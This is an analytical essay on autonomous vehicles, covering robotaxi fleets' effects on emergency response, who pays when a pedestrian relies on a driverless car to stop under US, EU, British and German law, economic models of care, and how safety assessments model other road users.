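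Smith says that emergency workers in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the AV companies. A city also pays for the response when a human driver breaks down or falls asleep at the wheel, so the subsidy is only the extra work that AVs cause, minus the work they save by preventing crashes. Waymo's reported safety record suggests that they could save a lot of work. But even if AVs reduce the total over a year, an officer who has to deal with a stalled car during a shooting is not available to help the victims.

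The authorities have begun to ask for more control over autonomous vehicles. From 1 July 2026, California's new rules on citing AV operators also provide for emergency geofencing, which means drawing an electronic boundary around an area to control the cars there. On 4 July, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards covering emergencies and major events.

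### Keeping the cars off the road

Stopping is a sound default for a single car that has just hit something or has nowhere safe to go, because the drivers behind can usually get round it. It works badly when a whole fleet meets the same problem at once, because the stopped cars block the routes that others would use to get round them. When the traffic lights fail at a junction, human drivers, unlike cars that share the same software, hesitate for different lengths of time, and the bolder ones get the traffic moving.

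Flooding has exposed the same difficulty. In the spring of 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into floodwater, in one case leaving a passenger to escape through a window. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that during a storm in November the cars could not get through the city's flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Stopping was better for the passengers than driving into deep water, but it delayed the people behind.

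Five days after those jams, Waymo withdrew its San Francisco fleet ahead of more storms. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that the pause began at 4 a.m. and had no end date, and that Lurie thanked the company. A car in its depot cannot block a fire engine, so withdrawing the fleet protects the public better than any rule for stopping on the street. It works only for emergencies that someone can forecast, and the power cut was not one of them.

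Withdrawing robotaxis before a storm works only while people have other ways to travel. Smith and a fellow scholar, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and "mass dependence on AVs". If most people in a city relied on robotaxis, withdrawing them could leave residents unable to evacuate, while keeping them in service could block evacuation routes.

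## Who pays when someone relied on the car to stop

Suppose a woman at a city crosswalk sees a driverless taxi coming while the signal shows "Do Not Walk". She steps out anyway, because in her experience these cars always stop. This one brakes late and hits her, and her injuries cost her $10,000. The taxi company can argue that she broke the rules and took the risk that its car wouldn't stop, while she can argue that the company gave her good reason to expect it to. Who pays depends on where the accident happens, and the outcome may affect how pedestrians behave and how the company designs its cars.

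### Sharing the loss in American courts

The law professor Eric Talley explains in *Automatorts* (2019) that almost every American state judges drivers by negligence. Drivers are negligent if they skip a precaution whose expected benefit exceeds its cost, and they pay only if the omission causes the harm.

States differ in how they compensate victims who were also careless. Until the mid-twentieth century most states refused them any compensation, and a few, including Alabama, Maryland and Virginia, still do. California and New York reduce the payment by the victim's share of the blame. Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas do the same, but a victim whose share exceeds about 50 percent gets nothing. The table shows what the woman would receive if a court blamed both her and the car's side.

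| Rule | She is 40% to blame | She is 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Any carelessness bars payment (Maryland) | $0 | $0 |
| Payment shrinks with her share (California) | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| The same, with a cutoff near 50% (Texas) | $6,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, ignoring her fault | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Under the negligence rules, the woman gets nothing unless someone on the car's side was careless too. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Lawmakers can also combine strict liability with a reduction for the victim's fault. She would then receive the same as in the California row, but without having to prove that anyone else was careless.

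An AV has no driver whose carelessness a court could examine. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that negligence describes states of mind, such as inattention, that only people can have. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this the "empty driver's seat" puzzle and, in discussing the Cruise crash, treats the company as the defendant because it designed the software. Talley similarly reasons that a court can judge only the design, because engineers decided how the car would respond long before it met the pedestrian.

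That makes the case one of product liability, which lets an injured person sue the manufacturer without having bought anything from it. American courts began allowing such suits in 1916, when a motorist who had bought his car from a dealer successfully sued Buick over a collapsed wheel. Most states call this liability strict, but Talley finds that the label is often misleading. Courts apply something close to strict liability when a product leaves the factory different from its design, and something close to negligence when the design itself is at fault.

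If a badly made sensor delayed the taxi's braking, the company would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. If the software worked as its engineers intended, the woman would have to show that they could reasonably have designed it better. This distinction is hard to apply to software, because a bug is arguably a defect in both design and manufacture.

By Talley's count, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina do not reduce product liability awards when the victim was careless. The woman could collect the full $10,000 in those states even though she stepped out on purpose.

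### Carelessness or foreseeable misuse

A court could find both that the woman was careless and that the company should have expected her. Her distance from the car when she stepped out would be important evidence. At 30 miles an hour, an AV needs about 17 metres to stop. If she stepped out 25 metres ahead, a working AV should have stopped, so the collision suggests something was wrong with the car. If she stepped out 12 metres ahead, no car travelling at that speed could have stopped in time, but the company might still have to explain why its car approached someone at the kerb so fast.

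Companies know from Millard-Ball's prediction and the shuttle trials in France and Greece that people may step out on purpose, so this misuse is arguably foreseeable. American courts usually judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks. A company that advertises its cars' caution also makes it more reasonable to rely on them.

However, designing for foreseeable misuse cannot mean guaranteeing that nobody is harmed. A car could rule out this accident only by driving very slowly past everyone who might step out, which would delay its passengers and the traffic behind. *Mind the Gaps* notes that British drivers already owe pedestrians a greater duty of care than pedestrians owe them, and should anticipate other people's risky behaviour. That supports slowing for someone leaning into the road, but hardly for every adult on the pavement.

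What is foreseeable also changes as people learn. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser warn in *When Engineering Meets Economics* that people adapt to AVs day by day, which makes it hard to verify how the cars will behave among them. A company that tested its software against how pedestrians behaved five years ago could not safely assume that they still leave as much room.

### What the pedestrian's care is worth

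Economists compare the cost of care with the harm it prevents. Suppose that waiting and looking costs the woman $2 in time and trouble, and cuts her chance of being hit from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If being hit would cause a loss of $10,000, her care saves 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 on average. This is more than the $2 cost, so by the cost-benefit test she is negligent if she doesn't wait and look.

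If the company or an insurer pays a share s of her loss whatever she did, being careful saves her only (1 − s) × $10. That exceeds the $2 cost only if s is below 0.8, so if they cover 80 percent or more, she has no financial reason to be careful.

Reducing a pedestrian's compensation when she is careless restores her reason to take care. Suppose a careful pedestrian recovers her whole loss and a careless one forfeits a fraction f of it. If a careless pedestrian has a 0.002 chance of a $10,000 loss, carelessness costs her 0.002 × 10,000 × f = 20f dollars on average, compared with $2 for care. A reduction of just over 10 percent is enough to make care less expensive, provided that a court would notice the carelessness.

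If an AV makes crashes ten times rarer, the woman's care cuts her risk only from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. That prevents $1 of expected harm but still costs $2, so taking less care is efficient and no longer counts as fault under the cost-benefit test. A court might still blame her for ignoring the signal.

Talley's more general model gives the same result for situations that the car can handle. A pedestrian's care would only duplicate the car's, so the ideal amount is none. But in situations the software cannot handle, the car contributes nothing, and the pedestrian should take more care than around a human driver.

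The tenfold reduction in crashes can hide this difference. If all the remaining risk comes from the one encounter in 100 in which a parked van hides the woman from the car's sensors, her risk in those encounters is 2 in 100, and care that halves it saves $100. Care saves nothing in the other 99. If she could tell the two kinds of encounter apart, she should walk freely in front of a car that can see her and be very careful beside a van. Talley shows that if pedestrians cannot tell the difference, they should take the same moderate care everywhere and the manufacturer should make the car more capable.

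If she cannot tell AVs from ordinary cars and AVs make up a fraction a of traffic, her care saves 10 − 9a dollars on average. The saving is more than $2 until AVs make up about 89 percent of traffic.

The calculation also counts only crashes, but a pedestrian who forces a taxi to brake delays its passengers and the drivers behind. If that delay costs them more than $1 in total, waiting is again worth its $2 cost, even in front of the safer car. The delay can easily cost that much on a busy street, but is less likely to on an empty one.

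### Injuries that money does not replace

Compensation pays for treatment and lost wages, but it doesn't take away the pain, and someone who dies cannot collect it. If the woman would pay another $10,000 to avoid the injury itself, taking care in ordinary traffic saves her $10 on average even when an insurer covers every bill. In front of the safer AV, taking care would then save her $2 in all, which equals its cost.

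Few people at a kerb work out who would pay if they were hit. Soni and Fox think that the volunteers in the test with a real self-driving car were avoiding intrusions on their personal space as well as collisions. People who stop because a car feels too close are not thinking about compensation, so they would be about as careful under strict liability as under any other rule.

If so, liability rules matter mainly for the company, which does weigh its costs. Full compensation would then do little to make pedestrians careless, but would give manufacturers a strong reason to build cars that stop. Drivers fit the economists' model better, because money can make up for a dented bumper.

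### A game between lawmaker, manufacturer and drivers

The most developed model of drivers' moral hazard comes from Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. A lawmaker moves first and sets the standard of care for human drivers and for AVs. The only AV manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, which fixes how careful all its cars are. Drivers move last. They know whether they are facing an AV, and they weigh the effort of driving carefully against their share of the expected crash loss. When a driver and an AV collide,

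driver's share = (k / c_H) / (k / c_H + 1 / c_A)

where c_H and c_A are the care taken by the driver and the AV, and k is the standard for drivers divided by the standard for AVs. If the AV took twice as much care as the driver, equal standards (k = 1) would leave the driver with 67 percent of the loss. A rule that is strict on AVs (k = 0.2) would leave the driver 29 percent, and one that is strict on drivers (k = 5) would leave 91 percent.

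With equal standards, AVs become more careful as they spread, because the manufacturer has to pay for more crashes. Drivers respond by taking less care around AVs than around one another. This continues until AVs make up about 70 percent of traffic, after which the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and drivers become slightly more careful again. Total crashes fall throughout, so drivers' moral hazard does not cancel the gain from safer cars.

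The opposite can happen if the manufacturer is concerned mainly with the cost of its sensors. Its cars then take much less care than people do. Drivers become more careful around them, but not enough to make up for this, and crashes increase until AVs reach about 40 percent of traffic.

In Di and colleagues' model, the lawmaker's best rule is stricter on drivers while AVs are the minority and stricter on AVs once they exceed half the traffic. Di and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule helps prevent moral hazard, but once AVs are the majority, the best rule makes AVs more careful and drivers less careful than equal standards would. The lawmaker accepts some carelessness from drivers because AVs can provide the same safety more cheaply.

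Di and colleagues also ran a version in which crashes make people less willing to buy AVs. AVs reached 36 percent of the market under the rule that was strict on them, 32 percent under the best rule and 28 percent under the rule that was strict on drivers. The rule that was strict on AVs helped them sell because it made them safer. It also produced the fewest crashes, at a total cost to society only slightly above the minimum. Public worry about crashes affected market share more than the liability rule did. When buyers were made four times as sensitive to crashes, the AV share under equal standards fell from 79 to 33 percent.

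These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Di and colleagues calibrated the human crash rate by dividing 69 crashes by 8,295 recorded incidents. They give the answer as 0.08, but it is 0.008, so their crash rate for human drivers is ten times what the data imply. They also assume that a driver's care around other people never changes, which rules out any carry-over from encounters with autonomous vehicles. The model contains no pedestrians, who risk more in a crash than drivers do and may respond less to money.

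### How much the manufacturer should pay

In that model, making the manufacturer pay more always increases safety. *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) adds buyers who choose between an AV and an ordinary car, which makes the effect on safety less simple. A policymaker decides what share of the damage caused by AVs the manufacturer pays for, and the AV's owner pays for the rest.

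When the manufacturer bears a larger share of the liability, it invests more in safety, which prevents crashes. It also charges more for its cars, so more people keep driving themselves. In the numerical results, the AV is always safer than the human-driven car, so the extra human drivers cause extra crashes.

The cost of improving safety determines which effect is larger. When Dawid and colleagues set their cost parameter at 0.001, the manufacturer made its cars so safe anyway that further investment prevented few crashes, and the best share for it to bear was zero. At 0.02, the cars were less safe to begin with and extra investment prevented many crashes, so the best share was 100 percent. The best share rises gradually from none to all over a range between these two levels. The main findings held in all but one of 60 checks with other settings, but Dawid and colleagues chose the settings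 rather than measuring them, so we can't tell from the results which case describes today's AVs.

When the manufacturer is not held liable, the owner still owes the victim compensation. The choice of whom to hold liable matters in the model because owners do not bear their full share. An owner liable for all of a 12-unit loss bears about 10.7 units, and the rest falls on insurers, or on the victim if the owner has too little cover.

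This division fits a privately owned car better than a robotaxi. The same company often develops a robotaxi's software and runs the fleet, so there is no separate owner to share the loss. Dawid and colleagues do not address how to divide the loss between that company and the person its car hits, and they leave out changes in how carefully people drive.

### The new European rules

If the woman were hit in the European Union, she could sue the manufacturer under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive counts software as a product. Article 5, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*,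 entitles "any natural person" harmed by a defective product to compensation, so it covers bystanders as well as passengers.

She would have to prove only that the car was defective and that the defect injured her, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Their examples concern users of a product, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning covers a pedestrian who counts on a car to brake.

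Even if the court found a defect, it could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her fault. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, member states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive on matters it covers. No member state could therefore copy Oklahoma and ignore the victim's fault in these claims. She may still have other claims under her national law.

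### Britain pays first and argues later

British law spares the victim a dispute with the manufacturer. *Automated vehicles*, the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Under the next section, the insurer can reduce the payment for the victim's contributory negligence, as in any other accident claim. If a court put the victim's share of the blame at 40 percent, she would get 60 percent of her loss without investigating the car's software. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the company responsible for the software, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

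The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves this arrangement in place and mainly regulates which vehicles may drive themselves. A vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without human control in the places and circumstances where it will drive. A person sitting in the car and ready to take over generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. A licensed operator must oversee any taxi with nobody in charge. Parts of the Act are not yet in force.

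The British rule suits this case well because it separates whether the woman is compensated from whether the software should have anticipated her, two questions that American courts decide together. She gets paid quickly, while the companies argue over the software. She still has a financial reason to be careful, because her own carelessness reduces the payment.

### Jaywalking in California

Millard-Ball thought that cities might respond to cautious cars by fining jaywalkers more often. California has moved the other way, and since January 2023 police there may stop someone for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. The law still requires pedestrians to take care for their own safety and does not change drivers' duty of care. The change therefore affects whether the woman gets a ticket more than it affects how much she recovers in court.

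The exception is also awkward to apply to AVs. It seems meant to cover a pedestrian who steps out so close to a car that it has to brake hard. But if the car is known to stop reliably, a careful person might see no immediate danger. An officer would have to judge whether the pedestrian was right to trust the software, probably without knowing how well it works.

### When drivers may trust other people to obey the rules

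Under the principle of trust in German law, a driver who obeys the rules may generally assume that others will do the same, so nobody has to brake for every adult waiting at a red pedestrian signal. But drivers must slow down and be ready to brake for children, older people and people who need help. They also may not rely on the principle when they can see that someone is about to break the rules, or when such behaviour is common enough to expect.

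The principle protects the driver from blame but does not settle who pays. The keeper of a German vehicle is liable for injuries it causes even when nobody was at fault, but a court reduces the payment if the victim was at fault. If that fault is serious enough, the court can reduce the payment to nothing. Courts normally don't reduce payments to children under ten for misjudging traffic.

If engineers could rely on this principle, an AV could drive past the woman at normal speed until she moved, as a human driver would. The software would have to recognise the exceptions, and a camera can tell a child from an adult more easily than it can spot someone who is confused. There is a related dispute over whether the reference driver in a safety assessment should have the same trust.

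AVs' caution also weakens the principle. As more pedestrians learn to step out in front of them, it becomes harder for a company to argue that it could not have expected someone to do so. The principle might still protect a human driver on the same street after it had stopped protecting AV companies.

### Giving less weight to people who break the rules

All these rules take effect after a collision. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that the car should take responsibility into account while it drives. Their software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for everyone nearby, calculated as the chance of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The car takes the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress.

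The software compares possible paths partly by the average risk to everyone involved. A responsibility term subtracts some, but never all, of the risk to whoever is to blame for the danger. The software judges blame by working out where each road user could lawfully go and counting a collision outside that area against them. Drivers always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. Geisslinger and colleagues mention pedestrians who run into the road knowing that the car will stop, and hope the term would discourage them.

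A simple example shows how it could change what the car does. The figures are in thousandths, and the last column counts only half of the woman's risk.

| | Risk to her | Risk to passengers and the car behind | Total | Total with her risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Brake gently | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The term makes the car brake gently instead of hard, which triples her risk to protect the passengers and the driver behind, who did nothing wrong. Defenders can say that this is fair because only she chose the danger. In the full method, other terms partly counteract the effect by favouring equal risks and protecting whoever faces the worst harm.

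The main objection is that software cannot know why someone is in the road. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a pedestrian who runs out may be careless or fleeing an attacker. The woman in the Cruise crash had crossed against the signal, but she was in the car's path because another driver had knocked her there. A child would lose protection for a mistake that German law excuses, unless the software recognised the child in time.

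The penalty is also out of proportion to the offence. A court that finds the woman 40 percent to blame reduces her damages by $4,000, and police in California might not even stop her, but she may lose a leg if a car brakes less for her. In a later lawsuit, the term could be evidence that the company had foreseen her behaviour and chosen to protect her less.

A more immediate problem is that the formula, as printed, divides the total risk by the number of people involved but does not divide the deduction. With two people, the woman's risk has a weight of 0.5, and a responsibility of 0.6 would reduce that weight to −0.1. This part of the calculation would then favour endangering her, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they meant to rule out. Dividing the deduction by the same number would fix this.

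Nobody knows whether the responsibility term would deter anyone from stepping out against the rules. Geisslinger and colleagues left it out when they tested their method in 2,000 simulated scenarios, because the simulated people did not react to the car. Without the term, the method moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, compared with a car that protects only its own passengers. The term would move some of that risk back to someone who breaks the rules.

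A car could instead brake equally hard for everyone and leave the courts to decide who was to blame. Its cameras record when the woman stepped out and how far away she was, so a court could divide the loss more accurately than it can after most accidents between people. The company holds the recordings, but the new European directive allows a court to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

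## How safety assessments model other people

The company that releases an AV and the regulator that allows it on the road have to judge the car in advance, so they must assume something about how other people will behave, whereas a court judging a collision can look at what the pedestrian actually did. If the car then changes how people behave, the assumption goes out of date. Only some assessment methods would detect the change.

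### Crashes per mile

The simplest method is to count crashes. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It shows how many crashes injured someone, and how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Change |
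|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figures because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human total would be about 696 and the reduction 74 percent. The reduction was 82 percent for crashes in which an airbag opened, which Waymo does not correct for underreporting.

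The 68 percent reduction that IIHS found covers a broader set of crashes, including those without injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Rates like these already include the effects of any adaptation. If pedestrians now step out closer to Waymos and some are hit as a result, those crashes are counted. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) reported 92 percent fewer pedestrian-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The latest figure is 93 percent over nearly five times the distance, much of it driven after Waymo made its cars more assertive. People's growing familiarity with the cars has therefore not caused a visible rise in pedestrian injuries.

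At the current human rate, the first 56.7 million miles would have produced about 20 pedestrian-injury crashes. Waymo had about 8 percent of that, or one or two, and another five or six in the next 215 million miles. These numbers are so small that the underlying risk could have doubled between the two periods without the counts showing it. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, because results from fewer miles are less certain, so the published reduction does not show the effect of the change in driving style.

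Rear-end crashes have fallen much less than other types. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The human figure counts vehicles, so it includes a rear-end crash between two human drivers twice. Allowing for this, an average driver would have been hit from behind about 85 times over the same distance. If the Waymo was in front in nine out of ten of its 88 rear-end crashes, other drivers ran into it 79 times. Waymos would then be hit from behind almost as often as human drivers, as the rougher calculation from California's reports suggested. The rates do not show how often the Waymo's braking was to blame.

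Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair but excludes some of the harm an AV might cause. If a Waymo stops abruptly, and the car behind it stops in time but is hit by a third car, the crash does not count. Crashes between cyclists and human drivers that result from carry-over do not count either. With its latest figures, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injury, which is right only if its cars had no effect on the crashes it does not count.

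City-wide crash totals are too noisy to show whether AVs affect crashes among other road users. Suppose AVs drive 1 percent of a city's miles and have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. They would then prevent about 0.8 percent of the city's injury crashes, and a 0.8 percent rise among everyone else would cancel the gain. Nobody could distinguish a change that small from ordinary year-to-year variation.

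Past crash rates are also a poor guide to the safety of a much larger fleet. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. But AVs are still a small share of traffic, and Millard-Ball's prediction applies most strongly once pedestrians can assume that any approaching car is an AV.

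To decide whether new software is ready, Waymo relies on tests before release and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not use these rates for that decision. Much of the testing takes place in simulation, where engineers have to model the other people on the road.

### Recorded people and simulated people

Engineers can replay a scene that a car's sensors recorded and put new software in charge of the car. In the simplest kind of replay, everyone else moves as they did in the recording. This works for the first second or two, until the new software does something the original car did not. If the car now slows down, a driver who was 12 metres behind in the recording does not react and passes straight through it.

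Recorded pedestrians can make new software look either too cautious or too dangerous, because they do not react to what it does. Suppose a woman in the recording waited at the kerb because the car kept its speed. If the new software slows for her, she still waits, and the test records a pointless stop. Suppose instead that she crossed because the original car slowed. If the new software does not slow, she walks into its path, although the real woman would have seen that the car was not stopping.

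Safety assessments can instead simulate people who react to the car. Many of these simulated road users are trained on recordings, so they respond to the car as people did at the time of the recordings. A simulated pedestrian can step back from a car that does not slow down, but will not become bolder after a year of meeting cars that always slow down.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, built a simulated pedestrian that learns by trial and error. It crosses at marked crosswalks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It sees only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and misjudges distances somewhat, as people do. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and it carries out each choice about a third of a second later.

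Points represent the simulated pedestrian's motives. It gains 40 for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision, 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle and 0.2 for each second. Over many attempts, it learns the behaviour that scores best. Wang and colleagues did not program it to hesitate at the kerb, abandon a crossing halfway or accept shorter gaps after a long wait, but it learned to do all three. It also did them more often in denser traffic in the cases where people do.

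The points also make the simulated pedestrian reckless. It loses 2 points by waiting ten seconds and 160 by being hit instead of crossing safely, so saving ten seconds offsets a one-in-80 chance of a collision. The training method makes it more impatient still by giving less weight to later rewards. Vehicles hit it in 7.5 percent of 10,000 test crossings, compared with 23.3 percent for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Real people are hit far less often than either. Avoiding this pedestrian is a demanding test for a car, but the number of collisions doesn't predict how many would happen on a real street.

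The most useful result on adaptation comes from a retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues. They first trained a simulated pedestrian with the rule that vehicles yield to pedestrians switched off, so it could not count on them to yield. They then continued the training in slower, lighter traffic where vehicles yielded much more. The pedestrian recalibrated: it came to hesitate less, abandon fewer crossings, and run or step back less often. But because traffic speed, density and yielding all changed at once, Wang and colleagues cannot say how much of the difference came from the yielding.

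Engineers could use the same technique to test an AV before release. They could train simulated pedestrians against the AV's own software until the pedestrians had learned how it behaves, then measure how often it hit them. Returning those pedestrians to traffic that does not yield would roughly test whether their learned behaviour carries over. The results would depend on the points, which Wang and colleagues chose themselves, and the model does not yet cover jaywalking, traffic signals or groups. The researchers warn that testers who rely on scripted pedestrians may underestimate the risk.

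### The attentive driver as a yardstick

Simulation can show that an AV would have hit someone, but not whether the collision was avoidable. To judge that, assessors put a reference driver, a model of a competent human, in the same situation and compare its performance with the AV's.

The United Nations' Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. These cars drive themselves along a motorway lane but can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, so they are not quite AVs. The regulation forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In one of its models, a careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in, a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s².

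A separate rule sets out which cut-ins the car itself must handle. If the merging car is slower by v metres a second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The threshold is the time to collision at which a car braking at 6 m/s² can just shed the difference in speed, plus 0.35 seconds for its response. With a difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, so the automated car must avoid hitting a driver who merges 14 metres ahead. If drivers learn that such cars always make room and start merging 11 metres ahead, the rule no longer covers the manoeuvre, and the car could have more collisions and still comply.

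NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, is Waymo's model of an attentive driver. It estimates when such a driver would react, based on how far events depart from what the driver expected. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, short for reference driver, which also models how the driver chooses between braking and swerving and revises that choice as the situation develops.

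The research behind ReD was published in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The model simulates a driver who considers many paths that another vehicle might take. At first the driver gives more weight to paths that obey the rules, such as staying in lane or giving way, because a driver who feared every possible path would never get anywhere. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will obey. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the centre line. With the same settings, it also came close to how people responded when a car pulled out of a side road without giving way.

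This driver trusts other people about as much as German law allows. The question is whether it should still do so after their behaviour changes. A driver who expects cut-ins reacts to one sooner than a driver who is surprised by it. If the reference driver's expectations date from before AVs were common, it will react later than contemporary drivers, and an AV will outperform it too easily. Schumann and colleagues set the norms by hand for each situation, so someone would have to notice the change and update them. They also assume that the other vehicle does not respond to the modelled driver, and none of the three situations involves a pedestrian or a cyclist.

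Comparing an AV with a reference driver also doesn't measure how often conflicts arise. In a 2022 comparison based on reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo reported that its software would have prevented 75 percent of the collisions and NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, 62.5 percent. If the same percentages held for ordinary conflicts, 1,000 conflicts would lead to 250 collisions for the AV and 375 for the attentive human. But if people got into conflicts with the AV 50 percent more often because they relied on its caution, it would also have 375 collisions, even though it would still do better than the reference driver in every comparison of the two in the same conflicts.

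### A collision outside a school

Waymo publicly made this kind of comparison after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph stretch. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV in front.

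The car braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services. These findings are preliminary, and by September 2026 the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report pointed out that outsiders could hardly verify this because Waymo had released no video.

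A rough calculation suggests that the comparison depends heavily on what "same situation" means. If the car took 0.3 seconds to react and then braked hard at 7 m/s², it must have been about 5.9 metres away when the girl came into view to slow from 17 mph to 6. From the same distance, a human driver who hits her at 14 mph must have started to brake after about 0.6 seconds, which is quick. The software therefore does better than a modelled human who is already a good driver.

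But if the AV had still been travelling at 15 mph, it would have stopped about 0.7 metres short of her. A human with the same 0.6-second response would have stopped in time from 12 mph, but at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit her before braking. Approach speed therefore matters at least as much as reaction time, and the company's comparison appears to use an approach speed of 17 mph for both drivers.

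NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough so near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) connected the collision with a wider debate about whether AVs can match human drivers. In this case the answer depends on which human driver is used for comparison, since a parent who knows the street might have crawled past the double-parked vehicles, while many other drivers would have passed them faster than the Waymo did.

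Nothing suggests the girl was relying on the car to stop. But the case matters for adaptation because a reference driver who enters the scene only when the danger appears cannot show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier. Where people have started to step out more often, a careful driver slows down. Waymo says ReD can model this anticipation, which would make it a stricter test than NIEON.

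### Assumptions about reasonable behaviour

Instead of imitating a human driver, engineers can write down what the car may assume about other people and derive a safe distance from that. The best-known scheme is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye proposed in 2017. An AV that follows its rules should never cause a crash, and if everyone followed them there would be none. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

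d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, and a is the most that the car behind might accelerate before it responds. The car behind then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the car in front brakes at b₂ at most. If d is negative, no gap is needed.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car behind might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds and then brake at 4 m/s², while the car in front might brake at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. It needs another 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres.

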